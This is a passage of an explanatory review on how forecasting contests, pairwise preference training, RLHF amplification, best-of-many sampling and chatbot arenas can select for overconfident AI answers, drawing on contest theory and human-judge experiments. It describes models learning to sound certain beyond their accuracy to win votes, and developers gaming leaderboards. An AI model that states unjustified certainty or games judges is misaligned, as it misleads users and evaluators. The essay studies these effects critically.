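The best forecasters do badly in the large field because they all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so in effect they count as one contestant. Less accurate forecasters do worse on average, but there are many of them and their errors differ, so a few happen to err in the right direction repeatedly. Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a 50% chance of happening. The score is the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better, and a perfect forecaster always gets 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% for each event averages 26, with a standard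 deviation of about 1, and beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With hundreds of contestants, some of whom make larger errors, the winning score is likely to be around 23.

The paradox depends on having nearly perfect forecasters in the contest. Aldous also tried errors of 5 to 35 points, 10 to 40 and 15 to 45. As the range moved up, more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, although the very best still won less often than one might expect. He assumed that contestants' errors were unrelated. Real forecasters read much of the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which probably makes it harder for a less accurate forecaster to win by luck.

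Aldous's inaccurate contestants are overconfident at the extremes, even though they don't deliberately exaggerate. The contestant ranked 100th has a typical error of 10 points. If that contestant says 95% and is off by that much, the true probability must be 85%, because it can't be 105%. In the middle of the range, errors in the two directions cancel out. A contest that rewards noisy forecasts therefore rewards some overconfidence as a by-product.

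### Why many questions change the incentives

Adding up scores over many questions makes the size of each win or loss matter more. Someone who says 100% and is wrong falls 0.51 behind a rival who said 70%, and has to make that up on other questions. Suppose both forecasters believe 70% on every question, but one always says 70% and the other always says 100%. The exaggerator wins 70% of contests with one question, 15% of those with ten, and almost none of those with a hundred.

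Small exaggerations are harder to deter. A forecaster who knew that her rival would say 70% on all hundred questions could copy 99 of the answers, say 71% on the last one, and win 70% of the time. This only works if she can predict the rival's answers almost exactly.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each has a realistic chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure of the other's answers and of the outcomes. When the result is in doubt, each small gain in score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. Forecasters who want to win therefore try to score well, and the scoring rule rewards honest forecasts.

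Asking many questions doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, though, because it also tends to separate strong forecasters from weak ones. Monroe and colleagues studied a forecaster who knows the true probabilities while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. Suppose one outcome of each event has a 90% chance. If she says 90%, she wins as long as the less likely outcome occurs in fewer than 30% of the events, and saying 70% instead raises that limit to 40%. She should therefore understate her confidence to protect her lead, however many questions there are, although with many questions she would almost certainly win anyway.

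A forecaster who is well behind has an incentive to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled forecasters to exaggerate in a large field, because each has to beat the best of the others. Some winners of real contests have done so.

### Contests that reward honesty

In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) proposed one remedy, which is to pay each forecaster according to their own score minus the average score of the others. Forecasters can't change their rivals' scores, so they do best by maximising their own, which they do by reporting what they believe.

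That doesn't work for a single prize that nobody can divide. Witkowski and colleagues proved that if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner, honesty can't always be strictly better than every alternative. A slightly different report would often leave the winner unchanged, and so would cost nothing. They therefore turned Kilgour and Gerchak's payments into lottery odds. With *n* forecasters,

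chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

In the 70% duel, an honest forecaster scores 0.79 on average, and one who says 100% scores 0.70. The honest forecaster now wins 54.5% of the time instead of 30%.

The drawback is that luck plays a large part. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues' second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs if they treat the questions as unrelated, and with enough questions the design almost always picks the best forecaster.

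However, it may need a great many questions. Frongillo and colleagues showed in 2021 that the number has to grow roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*, whereas picking the highest total score would need only about log *n* if everyone were honest. They proposed a compromise that also needs only about log *n*. It draws the winner at random, with odds that rise smoothly with total score, so a tiny change in one forecast can't change the odds much. Forecasters then have no reason to stray far from what they believe.

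Organisers have shown little interest in prizes that depend on a draw. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no meaningful competition had used either the lotteries or the compromise. The paper focuses instead on the outcome, which is a noisy guide to a forecast's quality because an event with a 70% chance still either happens or doesn't. If organisers could score forecasts against the true probability, honesty would be an equilibrium under fairly broad conditions, even with a single prize. In the duel, a judge who knew the true chance was 70% would prefer a report of 70% to one of 71%. So the incentive to exaggerate in the duel comes from ignoring margins when chance partly decides the outcome.

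Organisers don't know the true probability, so Srinivasan and colleagues' method compares each person's forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other forecasters. They tested it on a 2023 contest in which 1,683 people answered all 50 questions. The method's scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. But the forecasts already existed, so the test couldn't show whether people would be more honest under the new method.

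All these designs require forecasters to state probabilities and organisers to eventually learn the outcomes. Even Srinivasan and colleagues' method uses the outcomes to find the most accurate forecasters. When someone votes for "The capital of Myanmar is Yangon" without checking it, the organisers have neither a probability nor an outcome to score it with.

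## What the contest models predict for pairwise training and arenas

A contest can favour overconfidence whether or not anyone plans it. Some contestants exaggerate on purpose because they see that it improves their chances of winning, like the Kaggle winner who modelled his competitors' likely entries. In other contests, the prize goes to people who were already overconfident, as in Goel and Thakor's model of promotion. AI developers can plan to exaggerate, but pairwise training can favour overconfidence without such a plan, because it makes winning answers more likely whatever the reason they won.

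### Who competes, and for what

A language model goes through several contests before and after it reaches users. These contests differ in who competes, who judges, what the winner gets and how many rivals there are.

| Stage | Contestants | Judge | Prize | Rivals | Type of contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting comparisons | Answers to one prompt | Annotator or AI judge | The "chosen" label | One | Duel |
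| Reinforcement learning | Answers, each with its own score | Reward model | Becoming more likely | None directly | Average |
| Keeping the best sample | Answers to one prompt | Reward model or checking program | Reaching the user, or becoming training data | Several or many | Best of many |
| Choosing what to release | Variants of one model | Developer's tests or arena votes | Release | The other variants | Best of many |
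| One arena vote | Two models' answers | Visitor | One win | One | Duel |
| Arena score | Models | Many visitors | A higher rating | All other models, one at a time | Average of many duels |
| First place | Developers | The ranking | Publicity, users, investment | Every listed model | Best of many |

Only the race for first place looks much like a competition for a single promotion, and even there a developer can attract plenty of users without winning. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Models rated within 150 points of the arena's leader handled 70% of the text. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, though, and publicity may favor the top models more than usage does.

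### The same gamble pays in some contests and not in others

Suppose a model is asked when an event happened. It can give a safe answer, such as "in the 1840s", or guess the exact year, which it gets right 40% of the time. A judge who knows the date scores the safe answer 6 out of 10, a correct year 9 and a wrong year 2.

Guessing scores 4.8 on average, so training that rewards average scores discourages it. A guess also loses to the safe answer 60% of the time. But suppose a developer samples eight answers, four safe ones and four independent guesses at the exact year, and keeps the best one. At least one guess is right 87% of the time, so the developer usually keeps an exact year. If the developer then trains the model on the answers it keeps, the only guesses the model learns from are correct ones. The model may then state exact years without hedging when it doesn't know them. Samples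 from a single model often repeat the same mistake, which would weaken this effect.

The main step of RLHF trains a model to maximize its average reward. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, this average equals the model's average log-odds of beating a fixed opponent, plus a constant. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. They have no upper or lower limit, so one terrible answer can outweigh several narrow wins, whereas in a win rate every prompt counts for at most one win or one loss. Some training algorithms also subtract the average score of other answers to the same prompt. As with Kilgour and Gerchak's payments to forecasters, this doesn't change which answer scores highest.

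### Uneven quality hurts strong models and helps weak ones

Models are better at some prompts than at others, so *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) fits a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt. An ordinary leaderboard gives only the best fit on average. Averaging matters because, in the Bradley–Terry formula, a model's chance of winning rises fastest when the two scores are equal and flattens out as the gap grows in either direction.

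The table compares a model that has the same lead on every prompt with one whose lead is 2 higher on half the prompts and 2 lower on the other half.

| Average lead | Win rate with an even lead | Win rate with an uneven lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 behind | 27% | 39% |
| Level | 50% | 50% |
| 1 ahead | 73% | 61% |

When quality is uneven across prompts, the stronger model gains little from a bigger lead on prompts it would probably have won anyway, and loses a lot on the others. The weaker model loses little on prompts it would probably have lost anyway, and gains a lot on the others. Risk has the same effect in a duel between two contestants with normally distributed results. The average log-odds are the same in both columns, so a training step that rewards average reward favors neither even nor uneven quality, but a ranking based on win rates favors even quality in the stronger model and uneven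 quality in the weaker one.

The effect is small among today's leading models. In LMArena's sample table, the leader is 63 points ahead of the tenth model and should beat it 59% of the time. If that lead were 174 points larger on half the prompts and 174 points smaller on the other half, the leader would win 57% of the time, and its apparent lead would shrink to about 50 points.

This curvature affects confidence only when judges catch mistakes. A model that commits to an answer instead of hedging then wins more clearly when it is right and loses more clearly when it is wrong, so its results vary more. That could help a developer whose model is well behind, even if the model's average quality stayed the same, but it would hurt a leader. If judges don't notice mistakes, committing doesn't make results vary more, and any advantage must come from judges liking confident wording.

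### Each vote is a one-question contest

Exaggerating helped forecasters in the one-question duel but not over many questions, because the organisers added up scores and confident mistakes lost them many points. An arena adds up wins rather than scores.

Suppose two models forecast events that happen 70% of the time. One always says 70%, the other always says 100%, and voters who know the outcome always choose the closer forecast. The model that says 100% would win 70% of the votes and end up about 147 rating points ahead. More votes would make the ratings more precise, but a badly wrong answer would still count as only one loss. An arena vote is therefore the kind of contest that gives forecasters the strongest incentive to exaggerate, even after thousands of votes.

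But the comparison with forecasting is weaker because arena voters seldom know the truth. They may not penalize a confident answer for being wrong, or reliably reward it for being right. Whether it wins then depends on how voters react to confident wording and how often they catch errors.

### When a confident answer beats a hedged one

The following model is this reference's own and is meant only as an illustration. Two answers have the same content, but one is confident and the other hedged. The content is right with probability *p*, and if it is wrong, the judge notices with probability *d*. The confident version wins with probability *w* when the judge notices no error and with a lower probability *l* when the judge notices one. The judge notices an error in a share (1 − *p*)*d* of comparisons, so

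P(confident version wins) = [1 − (1 − p)d] × w + (1 − p)d × l

If *w* is above one half, the confident version has the advantage whenever

(1 − p)d < (w − ½) / (w − l)

Suppose judges choose the confident version 60% of the time when they notice no error and 20% of the time when they notice one. The confident version then wins more than half the time only if judges notice an error in fewer than 25% of comparisons. If the content is wrong 40% of the time and judges notice 30% of errors, they notice an error in 12% of comparisons, and the confident version wins about 55% of the time. If they notice 80% of errors, it wins about 47% of the time. The advantage disappears once judges notice 62.5% of errors.

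| Content is right | Judges notice 30% of errors | Judges notice 80% | Judges notice all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 53% | 41% | 36% |
| 60% of the time | 55% | 47% | 44% |
| 80% of the time | 58% | 54% | 52% |

When judges miss most errors, the confident version's win rate hardly depends on accuracy, rising only from 53% to 58% as the content goes from mostly wrong to mostly right. A reward model trained on comparisons like these learns to favor confident wording but learns very little about when it is justified.

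Careful checking doesn't completely remove the problem. With these numbers, even judges who catch every error favour confident wording when the content is more than 75% likely to be right. A language model optimised to win these comparisons would sound equally sure about claims that are 80% and 99% likely to be true. The forecasting duel is an extreme case of the same contest model. If judges catch every error and always choose the confident version when the content is right and the hedged one when it is wrong, the confident version wins more often whenever the content is more likely right than wrong.

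Nothing so far shows that the head-to-head format itself selects for overconfident answers. But marking each answer separately, unlike voting between two, can record how bad an error is. Suppose a judge notices an error 12% of the time, and then gives the confident version five marks less than the hedged one. The rest of the time, the judge gives it half a mark more. The hedged version then has the higher average mark, by 0.16, but the same judge could still choose the confident version in 55% of duels. So comparisons can favour confident answers where marks would not, if those answers win by small margins and lose by large ones.

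The model is crude. It leaves out ties, which would pull the win rates towards 50%, and it assumes that judges who notice no error react to confidence the same way whether the content is right or wrong. It also assumes that these judges prefer confident wording; if *w* were one half or less, the confident version would never have an advantage.

### How training can turn 55% into 89%

A 55% win rate sounds harmless, but training can magnify it. Standard RLHF looks for the model with the highest value of

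average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities for different answers have changed, and β is the penalty weight. This problem has an exact solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use as their starting point. With a confident and a hedged version of an answer, and a reward model that has learned the judges' preferences exactly, it becomes

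odds of a confident answer = starting odds × (odds that it wins a comparison)^(1/β)

A win rate of 55.2% means odds of 1.23 to 1. If the model starts out answering confidently half the time and the penalty weight is 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives about 8 to 1. The model then answers confidently about 89% of the time. The table applies the same formula to other penalty weights.

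| Penalty weight | Judges notice 30% of errors | Judges notice 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 25% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

Amplification magnifies whatever judges prefer, so it doesn't inherently favor confidence. If judges catch most errors, the same training makes the model hedge three times out of four.

Amplification also leaves confidence only weakly linked to accuracy. Suppose judges notice 30% of errors, the penalty weight is 0.1, and the reward model has learned exactly how preferences vary with accuracy. The trained model then answers confidently about 96% of the time when its chance of being right is 80%, and still does so about 75% of the time when that chance is only 40%.

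Xiao and colleagues give a similar example about opinions. If 51% of people prefer one answer and the model is trained without a penalty, it gives that answer every time. They use "preference collapse" for a related problem, in which the starting model is so lopsided that training almost ignores the minority's preference. When they sampled pairs of answers from two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of the two answers. They suspected this was partly because long answers are much less probable than short ones.

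How confident a model becomes also depends on where it starts. Training that raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 89% would raise a 1% share to only about 8%, and an 80% share to 97%. A finished model's confident style may therefore come largely from the model that RLHF started from, and only comparing the same model before and after training can show how much the training added.

Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the trained model's mix of answers matches the reward model's preferences. This produced unnatural text at first, so they applied the term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. For the two models, this version brought the mix of answers 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did. But they intended it for questions with no single correct answer.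 On factual questions, it would make a model confident 55% of the time because judges preferred confidence that often, so the model's confidence would not indicate whether its answer was correct.

Training would end at 89% if it worked perfectly. Developers often stop early, and Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that directly maximise win rates, including RLHF, fell short of their theoretical performance because they are hard to optimise. Real training may therefore amplify a preference less than the formula predicts. The formula also omits errors in the reward model that no judge would share, and training may push the model towards them.

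### What formal models of arenas leave out

Economists and computer scientists have begun to model arenas directly. In Raman and colleagues' model, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Its payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted by how much each capability counts, minus what it spends. A given investment always produces the same capabilities, so developers can't choose to make their capabilities erratic. The model also doesn't represent how sure an answer sounds.

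In Raman and colleagues' model, a developer who is behind gains more from each extra unit of capability than from the last, until it catches up. In an example with two developers, they show that this can keep the contest from reaching a stable outcome if voters distinguish sharply between AI models. When the developers are level, each wants to edge ahead, but once one leads, the other does best either to stop investing or to overtake it. These increasing gains would also make a fair gamble worthwhile for a developer who is behind, if the model allowed one.

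They also found in arena data that the leading models have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Smaller gaps mean less curvature and so less reason to gamble, but they also mean a small bonus for confident wording can lift a model past more of its rivals.

Win rates can also influence how developers spread quality across tasks. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) modelled users who choose an AI model separately for each task and usually, but not always, pick the best. Users would benefit from specialised models, but producers who maximise their win rate may make their models more alike. Donahue and Raghavan propose multiplying a model's chance of being chosen by the value of its answer. An arena could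 measure that value by asking voters to rate answers as well as choose between them, which would show how much better or worse an answer was. Their model assumes that only an answer's real value attracts users, so the remedy would not correct for confident wording if the same voter also overrated the answer.

#### Entering the same model several times

Developers can also gain by entering several models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied developers who want to come first on one or more leaderboards, such as the overall ranking or the ranking of models that anyone can download. Every score depends partly on luck because the number of votes is limited. An identical copy of a model draws its own votes, so it gives the developer another chance to come first. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming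 first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

Hays and colleagues proved that entering an extra copy helps any model with a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning, provided there are enough models and votes. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, one extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were largest in categories with few votes for each pair of models. Under their proposed fix, producers rank their own models in advance, and no model can score higher than one its producer ranked above it. A producer who can't predict which copy will be lucky then gains almost nothing from entering two.

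A developer who tests identical copies of a model and keeps the most popular one benefits only from luck, which can distort a ranking without making any model more confident. If the copies are replaced with variants that differ in style, the developer also selects for the style that wins votes. Collecting more votes reduces the role of luck but makes the selection for style more reliable.

A confident variant's win rate against a hedged version of the same model would probably overstate its advantage over other models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million arena votes and found that the log-odds of winning between versions of the same model were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry scores predict. If the same multiplier applied to confident and hedged variants, a 55.2% win rate between them would correspond to a score difference of 26 points instead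 of 36, and the confident variant would win 53.8% of the time against an unrelated model as strong as the hedged one.

A developer could still detect that difference. With 1,000 votes for each variant, mostly against evenly matched opponents, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The confident variant would come out ahead about 96% of the time, though the developer might never learn that wording was the reason.

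#### Training for the test

Developers can also train a model for a particular test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (*Leaderboard Incentives*, 2026) modelled developers who are rewarded by rank and can spend resources to raise a benchmark score without improving the model's underlying ability. They showed that such a contest generally has no stable outcome, because developers keep having reason to spend just enough to overtake a close competitor. When a stable outcome does exist, the ranking matches the models' underlying ability.

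Their remedy is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it, so that further preparation brings little improvement. In a case study of one benchmark, after 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. Confident wording could be an easy way to prepare a model for an arena, but arenas have no equivalent of this shared training. The closest is style control, which doesn't adjust for confidence.

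### The case that competition makes AI more honest

A more optimistic theory predicts that competition can protect users even when no provider shares their goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user, Alice, who consults several AI systems before making a decision. Each provider cares about what Alice does, but its goals differ from hers. The providers commit in advance to rules for how their systems will converse, and Alice knows these rules when she interprets what the systems tell her.

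The theory's main assumption is that some weighted average of all the providers' goals is close to Alice's own, up to a constant. In Collina and colleagues' example, a doctor consults AI systems that want to help patients but also favour particular manufacturers' drugs. Each drug has one manufacturer. If every manufacturer has its own AI system, the biases cancel out, and the average of the systems' goals is the doctor's goal.

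They proved three results under this assumption:

- If a perfectly aligned system could lead Alice to her best decision, she also reaches it in every equilibrium among the imperfect ones.
- If Alice sometimes makes mistakes when choosing an action, she still does nearly as well as with an aligned system, as long as such a system could tell her roughly how good each action is.
- If Alice tests every system and then uses only the one that benefits her most on average, she does nearly as well as with an aligned system, without further assumptions about what anyone knows.

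To see why the last result holds, suppose every system on offer serves Alice worse than an aligned one would. Switching to the aligned system would raise her benefit, and therefore the weighted average of the providers' benefits, so at least one provider would gain. That provider has a reason to offer the aligned system and win her as a customer.

The market assumption may be realistic for some kinds of bias. In Collina and colleagues' experiments, a weighted average of many AI systems' judgments matched human opinions on surveys better than any single system's judgments. They also computed equilibria for a simple version of the game in which Alice picks one system, and she did at least as well as the theory predicted. They did not test in either experiment whether the systems' confidence matched their accuracy.

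Overconfidence is a harder case because providers may all be biased in the same direction. If every provider benefits when users trust its answers, right or wrong, no weighted average of their goals removes that bias. The theory also assumes that Alice judges systems by how much they really help her. A company that tests several models on its own past cases, where it knows the right answers, comes close to meeting this assumption, but an arena visitor who votes on one unchecked answer does not. In the theory, Alice also adjusts for the way each system talks, much as investors could discount a guru's exaggerated forecasts, so confident wording alone can't fool her.

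More competition doesn't always help, even when users know what they want. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives an example in which a new model suits most users slightly better, so both competing platforms switch to it. Users with less common needs lose the model that suited them, and average welfare falls.

None of these models lets a developer choose an answer's confidence separately from its content. They also give contestants few ways to choose how variable their results are.

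| Model | What depends on chance | Ways to choose variability | Treatment of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues | Who wins each comparison | None | Left out |
| Donahue and Raghavan | Which model a user picks | Uneven quality across tasks | Left out |
| Hays and colleagues | Votes, and therefore ranks | Entering more copies | Left out |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | None | Left out |
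| Collina and colleagues | The facts, and what each side knows about them | No separate choice | The user interprets it correctly |

The formal work on arenas explains why developers might optimize for votes, but it doesn't show whether doing so makes models overconfident. The prediction that it does comes from combining that work with the older contest models and with assumptions about how people judge answers.

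### Predictions to test

- When judges can't check the facts, confident wording should beat a hedged version of the same content more than half the time. Its advantage should shrink, and may reverse, as judges catch more errors.
- If the head-to-head format adds to the bias, the same judges should favour confident wording more when they choose between two answers than when they mark answers singly. The difference should be largest where they would take many marks off for a confident mistake.
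- Reward models built from such comparisons should give confident wording a higher score even when the answer is wrong.
- Training on those scores should make a model more confident without making it equally more accurate, and a weaker penalty should widen the gap.
- Training on the best of many sampled answers should encourage exact but unreliable guesses more than training on average scores does.
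- In arenas, confident wording should gain the most votes on prompts that voters can't easily check. Where voters do catch errors, bold answers should help models that are well behind and hurt those that are well ahead.

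## Experiments with human judges: do people choose the more confident source?

Psychologists were studying whether confidence helps people sell advice long before people voted on chatbots' answers. Of their studies, Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) comes closest to testing the contest models. It describes three experiments in which volunteers sold advice to one another.

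### A market for advice

In one experiment, buyers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, a buyer chose one of four advisers, who each divided 100% among several weight ranges. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) gives the example of an adviser who puts 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each adjacent range, while a more confident one puts all 100% on 170–179. Before choosing, buyers saw the percentages but not the weight ranges. A 2009 New Scientist article, *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, appears to describe the same research.

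The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start. Over the rounds, advisers made their estimates more precise but not more accurate. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

In Radzevick and Moore's second experiment, each adviser had one customer and no rivals. Advisers were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. According to the New Scientist article, overconfidence did not escalate from round to round when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser. In a third experiment, competition also drove overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

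An adviser with no rivals only has to seem worth paying for, but one with three rivals has to seem surer than all of them, much as a forecaster who says 71% can beat one who says 70%. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe the same process among politicians as a confidence "arms race". If every candidate expresses complete confidence, voters can no longer learn anything from it.

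These experiments are the best evidence that a contest can itself produce overconfidence, beyond any general preference for confident people. They apply only partly to language models, because buyers had little to judge by except confidence and past results, whereas an annotator or arena voter reads both answers in full. Buyers also chose among four advisers instead of two, which gives each adviser more reason to stand out.

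The advisers could also exaggerate on purpose. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) cites Van Zant (2022) among the evidence that people overstate their certainty partly to make a good impression. A language model can become overconfident in training without this motive.

An older experiment came closer to a vote between two answers by asking college students to choose between two financial advisers. One was very confident that a stock would go up, and the other gave a more cautious estimate of the probability. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University (2001). Psychologists call this habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

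### Confidence can backfire when people see the results

In 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical eyewitnesses and found that an error hurt a confident witness's credibility badly, but a hesitant one's much less. They argued that people assume a speaker is well calibrated until they see evidence otherwise.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this with the weight-guessing task. In their first study, each of 184 participants received advice from one fictional adviser, whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the correct weight each time. High confidence raised the average credibility rating from 3.67 to 4.00 for advisers who were right, and lowered it from 2.84 to 2.23 for those who were wrong.

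The damage to the adviser's reputation didn't clearly affect participants' behaviour. They moved their estimates further when the adviser had a good record, but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved, whether the adviser had been right or wrong.

In a second study, with 377 participants, Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could find out whether the adviser was right. One group learned this for free, another never learned it, and a third could give up a lottery ticket to learn it. A ticket was a lot to give up, because participants could earn at most two per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved from their first estimate, as a share of the distance between that estimate and the adviser's.

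| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| Costs one ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The gap in the first row is small enough to be chance. The other two are statistically significant, and in both cases, whether the adviser was right made no significant difference. Participants without feedback followed a confident and accurate adviser about as closely as participants who could see that the adviser was accurate. But those without feedback rated the adviser as less credible (3.54 versus 4.41), so they followed confident advice more readily than you would expect from their ratings.

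Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Among participants who could pay for feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Participants who never paid moved 83% of the way toward a confident adviser's advice and 42% of the way toward an unconfident adviser's. Among those who paid, the figures were 67% and 68%. Participants chose whether to pay, so those who did may already have been less swayed by confidence.

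The illustrative model in the previous section assumed that judges are equally likely to notice an error however confident the answer sounds. If confidence reduces checking, the model overestimates how many errors judges notice in confident answers. Suppose the content is right 60% of the time and judges would normally notice 80% of errors, so the confident version wins 47% of comparisons. If confident wording cuts checking by a third, as it did in this study, judges notice only 53% of errors and the confident version wins 52%. The effect may be weaker in a head-to-head contest, because the judge also sees the hedged answer, which may prompt them to check.

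These experiments suggest that confidence helps a source when its accuracy is hidden or hard to check, and can backfire when its accuracy is obvious. A chatbot user can test code with little effort by running it, but has to look up the capital of Myanmar, and Arena doesn't reveal the right answer after a vote. Because the models are anonymous, voters also can't hold a model's past mistakes against it.

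Even a person who always uses the same chatbot may take a long time to notice that it is overconfident. Sah and colleagues' inaccurate advisers were wrong five times in a row, but a model that always sounds certain and is right 80% of the time has about a 74% chance of making at most one mistake in five answers.

### Which kinds of doubt people dislike

People don't object to every expression of uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Most of the studies were about that day's basketball or baseball games. The advice was always good, because it came from betting markets, but its wording varied. The table compares each wording with a flat prediction, such as "The Chicago Cubs will win the game", using results quoted in a blog post on the research, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

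| Wording | Participants' rating |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but ..." | Worse |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am 57% confident that ..." | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that ..." | Better |
| "I am very confident that ..." | Better |

Participants disliked advisers who doubted themselves, but not advisers who described the game as uncertain, except when those advisers said "probably". The studies don't explain why participants disliked "probably" but accepted "more likely".

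In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When one adviser made a flat prediction and the other said that the team had "about" a certain percentage chance, more than 80% chose the adviser who gave the percentage, regardless of which adviser was presented first.

This seems to contradict the experiment in which two thirds of students chose the overconfident financial adviser, but the two studies made different comparisons. Both financial advisers gave some indication of how likely the stock was to rise, and the overconfident one's estimate was more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared a percentage with a flat prediction. People may like a percentage because it shows that the adviser understands how unpredictable the event is, and still prefer a high percentage to a low one. This explanation fits one of their laboratory studies, in which uncertain advice did better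 against certain advice when the stated probability was larger.

Their 2023 paper extends the finding to people's use of advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a forecast, saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser, and could earn money for accuracy. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game, while others also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the advice over their own forecast when the advice came with a range. Information about the adviser's past performance did not change this. Participants chose between an adviser's forecast and their own, so the studies don't show which of two advisers they would choose.

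It is also unclear how far results about sports apply to factual questions. Nobody can be sure who will win a game, so an adviser who predicts the winner with certainty can look naive. But the capital of Myanmar is a settled fact, so answering "I'm not completely sure" reveals a gap in the model's knowledge. In Palmeira and Heath's *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025), reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but reflective thinking made no difference when the situation was highly certain.

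If the sports results carry over, models could learn to win votes without hiding their uncertainty, but they would have to give a probability instead of saying "I'm not sure". Pairwise training would favour this only if some of the answers being compared already expressed uncertainty this way.

### Assertive AI answers hide their errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make the models sound authoritative and persuasive in some cases, and cautious and uncertain in others. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the quality of 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, marked errors in them and rated their assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 of the answers for each type of error themselves.

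Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, but Hosking and colleagues' own check found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness and quality ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. That doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The cautious models refused to answer 24% of the time, up from 3.5%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results, but the remaining answers still differed in content, so the experiment doesn't compare confident and hedged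 versions of the same answer.

Another result suggests that annotators judge accuracy partly from their overall impression. In an earlier round of 900 answers, some crowdworkers saw an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. It was off topic but no less true, but they marked it as containing more factual errors. In the same round, refusing to answer lowered overall scores more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. A model that refuses to answer could therefore be scored lower than one that guesses wrong.

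Hosking and colleagues showed annotators two answers at a time but asked them to mark each one separately. This design is neither a vote nor true pointwise scoring, and it can't show whether choosing between the answers would have increased the bias. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. They treated this as only preliminary evidence about the effect of training, because the models differed in other ways.

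### Trusting one AI answer

Most later studies show users one AI answer and measure whether they accept it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. After each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose either to rely on the AI or to look up the answer. They never saw the answer itself, so only the wording of the opening could influence their choice.

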